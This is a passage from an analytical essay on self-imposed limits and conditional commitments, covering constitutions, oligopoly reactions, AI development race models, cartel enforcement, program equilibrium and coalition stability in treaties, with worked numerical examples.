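Even a clear line may fail if the ruler can divide the citizens. If he gives the second group 1 of the 3 he takes from the first, the second group does at least as well by standing aside, even if it is sure the first will fight. James II's reign fits this pattern. North and Weingast recount that he stripped his Whig opponents of political power and kept his throne. He lost it after he turned on his own supporters, who then joined the opposition.

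Weingast's 1997 article treats the Revolution more as the moment when people agreed to defend old rules than as the invention of new ones. This could explain why some historians find so little in the Bill of Rights that was new. Weingast's account is hard to test on a single country, because nobody recorded what seventeenth-century citizens expected of each other. *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, by Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui (2007), tested a version of the game and found that participants resisted together more often when they could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding. That supports the claim about expectations, though the stakes were small and the experiment did not compare clear rules with vague ones.

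The account implies that a voluntary limit works only if the people who could punish a breach recognise it at about the same time. A company's staff, customers and investors may all dislike a broken promise but do nothing if each group doubts that the others will see it as broken.

### Ulysses and his crew

Even so, the English constitution is not a case of self-binding. North and Weingast acknowledge that Parliament's side forced the new institutions on the Crown, often violently. William accepted limits he might not have chosen, in return for a throne and a war budget.

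Elster came to think that most constitutions are meant to bind others rather than their makers. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he withdrew his earlier comparison of constitution-making with Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others, and Elster now thought this closer to the truth than his own view. A majority that expects to lose the next election, for example, has good reason to protect its favourite policies from being changed by its successors. Elster also doubted that the makers of constitutions are reliably calm, since they often work during a revolution or after a defeat.

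The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would overpower his judgement, but a later majority that wants to change a constitutional right may have thought about it carefully and reached another conclusion. Waldron imagines a woman called Bridget who settles her religious doubts, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key with orders never to return it. Months later the doubts come back and she asks for the key. If the friend refuses, he is siding with her earlier opinion against her present one, not protecting her from weakness of will.

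Waldron's objection is strongest when people disagree in good faith, as they do about many rights, and weaker when nearly everyone can foresee the same temptation. Voters may agree that governments borrow too much before elections and still reward a government that does, which is part of the case for limits such as Germany's constitutional debt brake. But the people living under such a rule decades later did not adopt it, and their circumstances may have changed.

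Stephen Holmes had already defended constitutional limits on other grounds in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He was answering Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine, who thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. Holmes replied that rules also enable people to act, much as the rules of grammar enable them to speak. A nation that had to agree on how to vote before each decision would decide very little. Limits can also make a ruler more powerful. The English Crown, for example, could borrow far more once it had lost the freedom to default.

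This is a good defence of rules about elections, debate and the passing of laws, because a later majority could not act as a majority without them. It is a weaker defence of rules that prevent a later majority from choosing a particular policy, and Waldron's complaint is mainly about those. Many voluntary limits in business are of this second kind, since they forbid a product or a practice rather than set out how the firm makes decisions.

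### How long constitutions last

Jefferson calculated that a constitution should expire after 19 years, when a new generation would have replaced the one that made it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton used data on more than 900 national constitutions adopted since 1789 to estimate that a constitution's life expectancy is 19 years. The US constitution, in force since 1789, is a rare exception.

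Wars, coups and other shocks end many constitutions, but design also seemed to matter. Constitutions lasted longer if more of the public had helped write or approve them, which gives more groups a reason to defend the result. They also lasted longer if they were fairly easy to amend, because a country could then adapt the text without replacing it. More surprisingly, detailed constitutions outlived brief ones. Elkins and his co-authors suggest that groups who bargain over details learn more about each other and invest more in the agreement. Details can also make a breach easier to recognise.

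These are correlations, and a country that is already stable may find it easier to consult the public and bargain at length. The survival of a constitution can also overstate how long its limits last, because a country can amend away a limit on its government and keep the rest of the document. So the finding about flexibility does not show that a particular restriction lasts longer when it is easier to change.

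Ginsburg and Melton later cast doubt on how much the formal procedure matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), they found that a country's past habit of amending its constitutions predicted new amendments better than the difficulty of the procedure did. In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that governments tended to respect written rights more when organisations such as trade unions, churches and political parties exercised them. They found little such effect for rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech. This agrees with Hardin and Weingast, because an organisation can notice a breach and mobilise its members.

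Presidential term limits provide a closer test because terms are easy to count. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) examines presidents around the world since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in office. None simply ignored the constitution. Most sought an amendment, while others asked a court to reinterpret the limit or adopted a new constitution and claimed that it restarted the count of their terms.

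A clear limit therefore seems to deter open breaches, but a president can still look for a lawful way to change it. About a third of the attempts failed. Courts rarely stopped them, and widespread public opposition was a more common reason.

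## What happens to a limit when a rival does not share it?

A firm that restrains itself usually loses something to competitors that don't, whereas a country whose presidents respect their term limits loses nothing to a neighbour whose presidents ignore theirs. How much good the firm's restraint does depends largely on how its competitors react. They may do more of whatever the firm has given up, or they may start to hold back themselves.

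### Two ways a rival can react

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output. If one firm makes 4, the other earns the most by also making 4, so both make 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. One firm then limits itself to 3, perhaps because its factory pollutes a river. The cut raises the price, which makes extra units more profitable for the rival, so the rival raises its output to 4.5. Total output falls only from 8 to 7.5. Leakage, the share of one actor's restraint that rivals undo by doing more, is therefore 50 per cent. The restrained firm now earns 13.5 and its rival 20.25.

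In another market, two firms with no costs choose prices instead. Their products differ a little, and each firm sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Both charge 4 and earn 32. If one raises its price to 4.5, some customers move to the rival, whose most profitable price rises to 4.125. When the rival charges that price, both firms earn more than before.

| | Output limit of 3: firm, rival | Price of 4.5: firm, rival |
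|---|---|---|
| Neither firm holds back | 16, 16 | 32, 32 |
| One holds back, rival does not react | 15, 20 | 31.5, 34 |
| One holds back, rival reacts | 13.5, 20.25 | 32.06, 34.03 |
| Both hold back | 18, 18 | 33.75, 33.75 |

If the rival did not react, the firm that held back would lose a little, whether the firms choose output or prices. The rival's reaction makes that loss worse when they choose output and turns it into a small gain when they choose prices. In both cases the rival gains more than the firm that held back, so each firm would rather let the other go first.

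*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) named the two situations. Actions are strategic substitutes if, when one firm does more of something, its rival profits less from doing more of it too, as with output here. They are strategic complements if the rival profits more, as with prices. Bulow and his co-authors showed that the same aggressive move can help or hurt the firm that makes it, depending on which case applies.

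*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) classifies commitments partly by how rivals respond to them. A commitment that makes a firm compete less aggressively can be profitable if rivals become less aggressive in return (the "fat-cat effect"). If rivals would become more aggressive, the firm should avoid the commitment and keep a "lean and hungry look".

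Even with complements, the firm can set itself too strict a limit. In the price example, it would earn less than its original 32 if it charged more than about 4.57. The firm also has to be bound to its limit, because time inconsistency arises here too. Once the rival has raised its price to 4.125, the firm could earn 32.50 by cutting its own price back to about 4.03.

### When does a higher standard spread?

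People who hope for a race to the top assume that standards are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm raises its standards, its rivals have more to gain by raising theirs. This is plausible if one supplier's published safety tests lead buyers to ask every supplier for them, because a rival without tests then loses sales. It is less plausible for a limit that reduces a firm's sales or delays its product, since rivals can serve the customers it turns away without changing their own standards. Rivals may therefore copy a firm's promise to publish its tests, but respond to its promise to delay risky products by taking its customers.

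Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are usually closer to the output example. If one country cuts its emissions, climate damage falls everywhere, so other countries have less to gain from cutting their own. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, concluded that a unilateral cut at best reduces total emissions by less than the cut itself, and may increase them.

Later economists found exceptions. In *Free trade and global warming*, Copeland and Taylor (2005) divided a country's reaction to foreign emissions cuts into three effects. The country can free-ride on the cleaner climate. It may also attract polluting industries from the countries that have cut, which they call carbon leakage. Its income may change too, which affects how much it is willing to pay for a cleaner environment. This income effect can outweigh the other two and lead the country to reduce its own emissions.

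In Brandt (2013), when other governments are unsure how harmful pollution is, a country that makes a costly unilateral cut can convince them that the damage is high, and they then cut more as well. But a country that wants others to act has a motive to exaggerate the danger, so the signal works only if it is credible. An AI developer that delays a product for safety reasons might influence its rivals in the same way, unless they suspect that the product simply wasn't ready.

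### A race for a single prize

Firms that share a market can usually all make some profit, but in a race for a single prize the losers may get nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of capability minus safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures hostility between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

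When m = 2, e = 1 and no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. A win is worth s, the team's safety level, so the team gains 0.005 × s. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, those are half of all cases, so the loss is 0.01 × ½ = 0.005. Since s is at most 1, cutting safety never benefits the team. With four teams, they are only a quarter of cases and the loss is 0.0025, so cutting safety benefits a team as long as s is above 0.5. All four teams therefore go down to 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

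When n teams have no information, each chooses s = m/(e × n), or full safety if this is more than 1. The next table shows the risk of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong et al., still with m = 2.

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
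| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

More information raises the risk here because a leader that can see how close its rivals are knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. With e = 1, a leader whose capability is 0.3 above the runner-up's has to lower its safety to 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The leader therefore wins with a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

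Adding teams can make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against three rivals than against one. This matters most when skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. With m = 8 and e = 1, going from two teams to four lowers the risk from about 2.1 to 1.25 per cent.

Armstrong and his co-authors did not consider a team that binds itself, but their model can be solved for that case. Suppose one of four teams publicly commits to full safety, with m = 2, e = 1 and no information. The other three raise their safety from 0.5 to about 0.6, because each is now more likely to win and so has more to lose by taking risks. The total risk falls from 50 to about 36 per cent. If the other teams stayed at 0.5, the total risk would fall only to 46 per cent, and the committed team's chance of winning would fall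 from 25 to 8 per cent.

The race model, which people often cite as a reason why restraint must fail, allows for a modest race to the top. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a firm that cuts its safety in this model encourages its competitors to cut theirs, and a firm that raises its safety likewise encourages them to raise theirs. The committed team's chance of building a working AI first still drops from 12.5 to about 10 per cent, so it would not choose the limit if it cared only about being first.

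In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that danger increases when the industry building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is split into more firms. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and in a more fragmented industry a larger share of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. The pressure also seems strongest on those who are losing. In the laboratory races of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more inclined to take unsafe options when they had fallen behind.

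### When rivalry does not erode safety

Competition has a different effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms earn profits continuously, and each can change its speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers have learned to control, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but while it is above, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

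In an invented example, a firm at full speed adds 40 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 20 points off its rival's. The threshold rises at half of full speed, the rate of disaster above it is constant, and both firms discount future profits at 25 per cent a year. Each firm's profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both go at full speed and by 10 per cent if both keep to the threshold.

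Joint restraint is therefore better for both firms once the rate of disaster is above 10 per cent a year, because the danger outweighs the extra growth. Below that rate, restraint cannot last. Between 10 and 20 per cent, the firms are in something like the assurance game, and either joint racing or joint restraint can last. Above 20 per cent, a leader gains by slowing to the threshold even if its rival never slows, because it gives up 20 percentage points of growth but avoids a larger danger, at least until the rival catches up.

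In the middle range, misjudging the rival need not be ruinous. Fudenberg and Koh analyse a case in which a leader slows down, the rival keeps racing, and the leader later resumes. The leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. That loss is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit, but a firm that also cared a little about the harm to everyone else might accept it.

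Both models include a disaster that hurts everyone, but they differ because they treat second place and waiting differently. In the race for a single prize, a disaster would be no worse for a hostile team than coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm in second place still earns profits that a disaster would destroy. Safety also improves while the firms in that model wait, whereas the racing teams gain nothing by waiting.

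The models also differ in whether competitors can react to each other, which explains their different results on information about rivals. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to undercut it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can respond to a breach, but restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress long enough to build a lead before its rival reacts. AI developers are somewhere between the two models. They earn continuing revenue and can see each other's products, but they don't fully see each other's unreleased systems, and some may believe that the first to build a sufficiently powerful system will win nearly everything.

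Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what one developer's restraint would achieve in a model where developers compete for a prize for arriving early and a catastrophe would destroy every developer's stake. Three developers each put half of their computing power into making their models more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that cut this share to almost nothing would reduce the risk to 6 per cent. If only one developer adopts the limit, its rivals cut their share from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

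There is no leakage in this case because the rivals slow down too. A developer that is already likely to win has less to gain from going faster, though Gan finds that the rivals may speed up if the prize is small. If the rivals had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent on Gan's formula. The lone limit achieves so little mainly because two of the three developers remain unrestrained. Gan took the scenario's 75 per cent from a forecasting group's worked example and chose other inputs to fit it, so the direction of the effects deserves more weight than their size.

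### Would someone worse take the lead?

Some developers argue that their restraint would do harm because a less careful rival would take the lead. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, sums up a common version of this argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a similar argument to explain why it develops powerful AI at all.

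To test the argument with illustrative numbers, suppose that whoever leads will build a system that may cause a catastrophe. The risk is 2 per cent if the careful developer leads and 10 per cent if its rival does. The total risk is the sum of each developer's risk multiplied by its chance of leading.

| | Careful developer's chance of leading | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
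| Nobody holds back | 60% | 2% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Careful developer holds back, rival does not | 20% | 1% | 10% | 8.2% |
| Careful developer holds back, rival follows | 60% | 1% | 4% | 2.2% |

If the rival takes advantage, the careful developer halves its own risk but raises the total risk. If the rival also holds back, the total risk falls by more than half. With these numbers, holding back lowers the expected risk if the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

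The argument is therefore sound only under some assumptions, mainly about the rival. If the rival's risk stays at 10 per cent, holding back raises the total risk unless the careful developer keeps at least a 53 per cent chance of leading, which means losing less than 7 of its 60 percentage points. But if the rival follows its example and cuts its own risk to 6.25 per cent, the total is no higher than before, even though the rival takes the lead. A developer that uses this argument should say why the rival would not respond and how much ground a particular limit would lose. The loss may be very small for a limit such as a month of extra testing.

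The same arithmetic can justify taking more risk. Suppose the careful developer could raise its chance of leading from 60 to 80 per cent by cutting corners. Its own risk could then nearly double, to almost 4 per cent, and it could still claim to have made the world safer. That claim assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival also cut corners and its risk rose to 12 per cent, the total risk would be 5.6 per cent, higher than the original 5.2 per cent. A developer that repeats the argument each time it falls behind may gradually lose the safety advantage the argument depends on.

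A further objection is that every competitor can believe it is the careful one. Suppose two developers are equally likely to lead, and each would pose a 6 per cent risk if it led. Each thinks its own risk is 2 per cent and its rival's is 10. Suppose also that holding back halves a developer's own risk but, if its rival does not hold back, cuts its chance of leading from 50 to 20 per cent. Each developer then calculates that holding back alone would raise the total risk from 6 to 8.2 per cent, so neither does. In fact, the total would fall to 5.4 per cent if one held back and to 3 per cent if both did.

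Governments can fall into the same pattern. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the name "Saviour's Trap" for a race in which the competitors' systems carry different risks. A competitor that believes its own system is safer has another reason to win.

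Defenders of the argument can reply that one of two rivals may be the more careful one, even though both cannot be, and that a developer need not be certain it is the one. If the developer in the table has things backwards, its own risk is 10 per cent, or 5 if it holds back, and its rival's is 2. Holding back would then lower the total risk from 6.8 to 2.6 per cent. Even with that possibility, if the rival will not follow, refusing to hold back makes sense as long as the developer is at least about 58 per cent sure that it is the more careful one.

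That reply works only if the 58 per cent is based on good evidence. A developer's confidence in its own care is poor evidence, because the belief is convenient and its rivals probably believe the same about themselves. Better evidence would be test results that outsiders can check, or a record of costly precautions that its rivals did not take. Without such evidence, an outsider who hears the same argument from two competitors has no reason to accept it from either.

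## Does a limit last longer if it depends on what rivals do?

A firm that can't count on its rival to hold back too can make its own restraint depend on the rival's. Suppose again that a firm gets 5 if it defects alone, 3 if both firms hold back, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone holds back. If the firms meet only once, both defect. If they meet every year, each can hold back until the other defects, and then defect every year after that.

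A firm that breaks this arrangement gains 2 in the first year, because it gets 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. With a discount factor of d, those later losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) today, which is at least 2 if d is 0.5 or more. In general, joint restraint can last if

d ≥ (defecting alone − joint restraint) / (defecting alone − joint defection)

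With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the payoff for defecting alone rises to 9, the right-hand side becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, so the firms have to be more patient.

A firm's threat to drop its limit if its rival does is credible, because once the rival has dropped its own limit for good, the firm does best by doing the same. If the firm would keep its limit regardless, even a patient rival faces no such threat.

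Patience makes joint restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to defect every year, both will, and neither gains by showing restraint alone. A long future can even delay an agreement, because firms that expect to live with its terms for decades have more reason to hold out for better ones.

The contest may also end, which makes future payoffs count for less. Suppose a firm values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's but sees only a 60 per cent chance that it will still be competing with its rival by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so restraint can survive if the prize is 5 but not if it is 9. If the chance of continuing drops to 50 per cent, the factor is 0.45 and restraint fails even with the smaller prize. This kind of promise is therefore poorly suited to a race that somebody may soon win, because the prize is large and the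 end may be near.

### When the temptation varies

Economists developed much of this theory to explain cartels, whose members limit production or keep prices up at their customers' expense. Cartel members face the same temptation to break their limits as firms that limit themselves for better reasons.

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986), firms see how strong demand is before they act. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom wins unusually large sales, but the others punish it in later years, when demand will on average be ordinary. Undercutting is therefore most tempting in a boom. The firms respond by aiming for a lower price then, which reduces the gain from undercutting.

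Firms can loosen a self-imposed limit in the same way. Suppose d is 0.6 and the prize is 5 in nine years out of ten but 9 in the tenth. A firm that cheats loses future cooperation worth at most 3. That loss is enough to deter it in an ordinary year, when it would gain 2 by cheating, but not in a tempting year, when it would gain 6. Suppose also that the firms can hold back partly, and that the benefits of restraint and the gain from cheating shrink in proportion. If they agree beforehand to keep only 47 per cent of the limit in tempting years, a firm that cheats in such a year gains 2.82 but loses 2.84, so the reduced limit holds. Barro and Gordon's policymaker had to loosen his inflation target for a similar reason.

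*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), an earlier version of the model, also covers firms that must choose between full cooperation and none. These firms stop cooperating whenever demand is high. This lowers their average profits, so they have less to lose by cheating, and cooperation becomes harder at other times too.

The evidence from real industries is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their model in cement prices and in the conduct of American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions across a wider set of manufacturing industries. But prices moved against the business cycle more in high-margin industries than in others, as the model predicts.

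### When nobody can tell who cheated

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms can see exactly what their rivals did. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price could result from cheating or from weak demand. If members ignored low prices, they could cheat without being punished. So they respond to any sufficiently low price with a period of open competition, even though each can work out that nobody had a reason to cheat.

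In an invented example, two firms watch for a warning sign that appears in 60 per cent of years if one of them breaks the limit and in 10 per cent if neither does. If they abandon the limit for good at the first sign, it will last ten years on average even if neither breaks it. The firms also need to be more patient than before, with a discount factor of 0.71 instead of 0.5, because a breach may go unnoticed and the limit may end even if both firms keep to it.

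The firms can do better by suspending the limit for a time than by dropping it permanently at the first alarm. If d is 0.9, a suspension of three years is slightly too short to deter cheating, but four years is enough. The firms then hold back in about ten years out of fourteen, and each averages 2.5 a year after discounting, compared with 2.1 if they drop the limit permanently. In this model the limit would not work without the suspensions, although a critic who saw one might conclude that the limit had failed.

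Now suppose the firms hire an auditor who catches 90 per cent of cheats and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of honest years. The discount factor they need falls to 0.53, a two-year suspension is enough if d is 0.9, and honest firms go about a century between alarms on average. The longer gap between alarms is due entirely to the lower false-alarm rate. If the auditor caught 90 per cent of cheats but still raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of honest years, cheating would be less attractive, but honest firms would suspend their limit as often as before.

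Firms can also scale their response to the size of a rival's shortfall, so that a small mistake leads to a small correction. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* proposes that players who fell short in one period take on more of the effort in the next, roughly in proportion to their shortfall, while the total effort stays the same. It proves that under certain conditions no player or group of players gains by departing from this scheme. But the scheme requires measuring the shortfall, which is harder than noticing that a rival has abandoned a limit altogether.

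### Promises that depend on other promises

All these arrangements rely on the firms meeting again. But Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that two players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once if each hands the decision to a computer program that can read the other's program. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the two programs are identical and otherwise defects, both cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces one that defects, and gets at most 1.

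Tennenholtz extended the result to other games and larger groups. Programs of this kind can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if all the others worked against it.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, obtained a fuller result for two players. The players can also coordinate their random choices, and neither has to make a commitment. One example is a divorce in which each spouse hires a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If the lawyers know each other's type, both spouses can safely hire flexible ones.

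The flexible lawyer responds to the kind of lawyer on the other side before seeing how that lawyer behaves. If two players each promise to match whatever the other does, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting, so the promises don't determine which will happen. Some pairs of promises cannot both be kept. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's.

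These theorems show which outcomes conditional promises could produce, both good and bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices may not be natural in real life and that the parties still have to settle on one of many possible agreements. They suggest that, where the law allows, the parties could use ordinary contracts and discuss them beforehand so that both sides sign the same text.

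The theorems also require that each side can read the other's commitment and that the commitment determines what its maker does. A program meets the second requirement because it does what its code specifies. A company's published policy may be readable, but its managers can interpret it generously or amend it after a rival has relied on it. Even when programs make the commitments, if they compare each other's text to decide whether to cooperate, a trivial difference in wording can lead to defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's solutions of this kind "very brittle" and study less fragile programs that run their opponents' programs instead. Companies whose safety policies differ in structure and vocabulary would similarly struggle to tell whether they had promised the same thing.

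### Why one departure can end an agreement

With more than two firms, some may prefer to let the others limit themselves. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studied countries that share a natural resource and have no outside authority to enforce an agreement. In both of its models, such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, holding back costs a firm 10, and each firm that holds back gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 3.

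| Firms holding back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

Suppose the firms in the agreement keep to the limit only if that is better for them than all dropping it. The agreement then holds with exactly four members. If one of the four leaves, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop, and the firm that left gets 0 instead of 2. No member wants to leave, but a single exit for any reason would end the agreement. Five members would not hold, because a firm that leaves gets 12 instead of 5 while the remaining four carry on. The ten firms earn a total of 80 when four hold back, compared with 200 if all ten did.

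They might try to solve this by agreeing that the limit starts only when all ten have signed. If any firm refused, everyone would then get nothing instead of 20, so every firm would sign if it believed the condition would be kept. But suppose nine have signed and the tenth refuses. The nine would get 17 each by starting without it and nothing by waiting. The tenth firm can foresee this and refuse to sign so that it gets 27. So the firms also need a way to commit to the start condition, because they may later want to waive it.

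The stable number is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 10/3, so the stable number is four. If each restrained firm brought a benefit of only 1.05, all ten would stay in, but each would gain just 0.5 from the agreement. In this example, everybody joins only when the agreement does little for its members. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation varies greatly with the problem, from fewer than three to 200 or more.

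Members can change these incentives by penalising outsiders. Suppose each member refuses some business with every outsider, and each refusal lowers the outsider's payoff by 2 without affecting the member's. With three members, another firm still does better by staying out. Once there are four, a fifth gets 5 by joining and only 4 by staying out, and the advantage of joining grows as more firms join. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes how trade sanctions can turn joining a treaty into such a coordination game, in which countries want to join if enough others do. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members.

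Barrett also distinguishes complying with a treaty from joining it. Countries have an excellent record of complying with the treaties they join, but they can stay out of those they would find inconvenient. He criticised the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases for concentrating on targets and timetables when participation and enforcement were the harder problems.

Real groups are less precisely balanced than the four firms in the example, and some survive a departure because their members have other reasons to stay. But one departure can lead to others, as happened before the Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed in 2025.

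### Where the limit starts

A firm can make its restraint depend on a rival's behavior in two ways. With an escape clause, it holds back from the start and stops once it has evidence that the rival is defecting. With a start condition, it doesn't hold back until it has evidence that the rival is holding back.

The table compares them with an unconditional limit over ten years. With good evidence, the firm learns at the end of each year what its rival has been doing. With poor evidence, it has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding out. The evidence is never false, and the firm does not change course again after acting on it.

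| The firm's limit | Evidence | Rival always holds back | Rival never holds back | Rival has the same kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Good or poor | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Escape clause | Good | 10 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| Escape clause | Poor | 10 years | 4.5 years | 10 years |
| Start condition | Good | 9 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| Start condition | Poor | 5.5 years | 0 years | 0 years |

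*Average number of years in which the firm holds back.*

When the rival's conduct is fixed and the evidence is good, the two conditional limits differ by only one year. With poor evidence, the gap widens to about four and a half years because the firm spends more time in its starting position.

The gap is widest in the last column. Both kinds of firm are willing to hold back if their rival does. Two firms with escape clauses hold back for all ten years and get 3 a year each. Two firms with start conditions never begin and get 1 a year each, even if the evidence is perfect, because each is waiting for the other to go first.

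Kalai and colleagues' distinction suggests a way out of this deadlock. A firm can commit to start holding back when its rival makes a promise, rather than when the rival acts. If each firm pledges to hold back once the other has signed the same pledge, both can sign and both begin. This works only as well as the pledges bind, since a firm that signs and then defects benefits from its rival's restraint without holding back itself.

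The escape clause has a weakness too. A rival that knows it has only a 20 per cent chance of being discovered each year can defect and expect to get 5 a year for several years before the other firm reacts. Deterring it requires a discount factor of at least 0.83, instead of 0.5. If the evidence could also be false, two honest firms might suspend their limits by mistake, as Green and Porter's cartel does. An escape clause is therefore a reasonable risk if the firm can recover from a period of one-sided restraint, but a start condition is safer if such a period would leave it unable to compete.

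The party that judges the evidence often wants to be free of the limit. If the limit starts only once a rival holds back, that party can avoid it by remaining unconvinced that the rival is doing so. Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors' conduct have the same problem. An outside auditor helps in either case, but the drafters should still specify what happens if the auditor cannot reach a conclusion.

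### Punishing only those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers can pledge to each other to take precautions. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. In the main example, a developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its own winnings. Developers tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

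If the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, the developers do best as a group by skipping precautions. Above 78 per cent, developers who take precautions outcompete those who skip them. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the group would be better off if everyone took precautions, but skipping them spreads.

A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. If one of them then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can slow down the one that broke it. Nobody is allowed to punish a developer that declined to pledge.

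In the lower part of the middle range of risk, conditional restraint does best. The most successful developers keep their pledge to a partner that has also pledged, punish a partner that cheats, and skip precautions when facing anyone who has not pledged. At higher risks, unconditional restraint does best, and developers that take precautions without any pledge become the most common. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a leader gains by slowing down alone once a disaster is likely enough.

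In the model, some developers make the pledge and then break it if punishing a developer for doing so slows the punisher just as much. Punishing every unsafe developer, including those that never pledged, discourages risk-taking even when the risk is low and the group would gain from it.

That last result depends on counting only the developers' own payoffs, which is how a 30 per cent chance of disaster can be worth taking in the model. People outside the race who would suffer from the disaster would presumably disagree. It is also unclear how one company could detect a breach and lawfully slow a competitor down. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts or making violations count against a developer's public reputation.

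Later work in the same line of research looks beyond isolated pairs. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that individual and collective interests conflict less when developers differ widely in how many others they interact with, which reduces the need for regulation.

Han and colleagues expect voluntary pledges to work in larger groups too, but Barrett's argument gives some reason to doubt this. In a race between two developers, one can skip precautions if the other refuses to pledge. In an industry of ten, a developer usually cannot take precautions towards nine rivals and skip them towards the tenth, so one that refuses to pledge still benefits from the others' restraint.

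## What do people do in experiments when a rival stops holding back?

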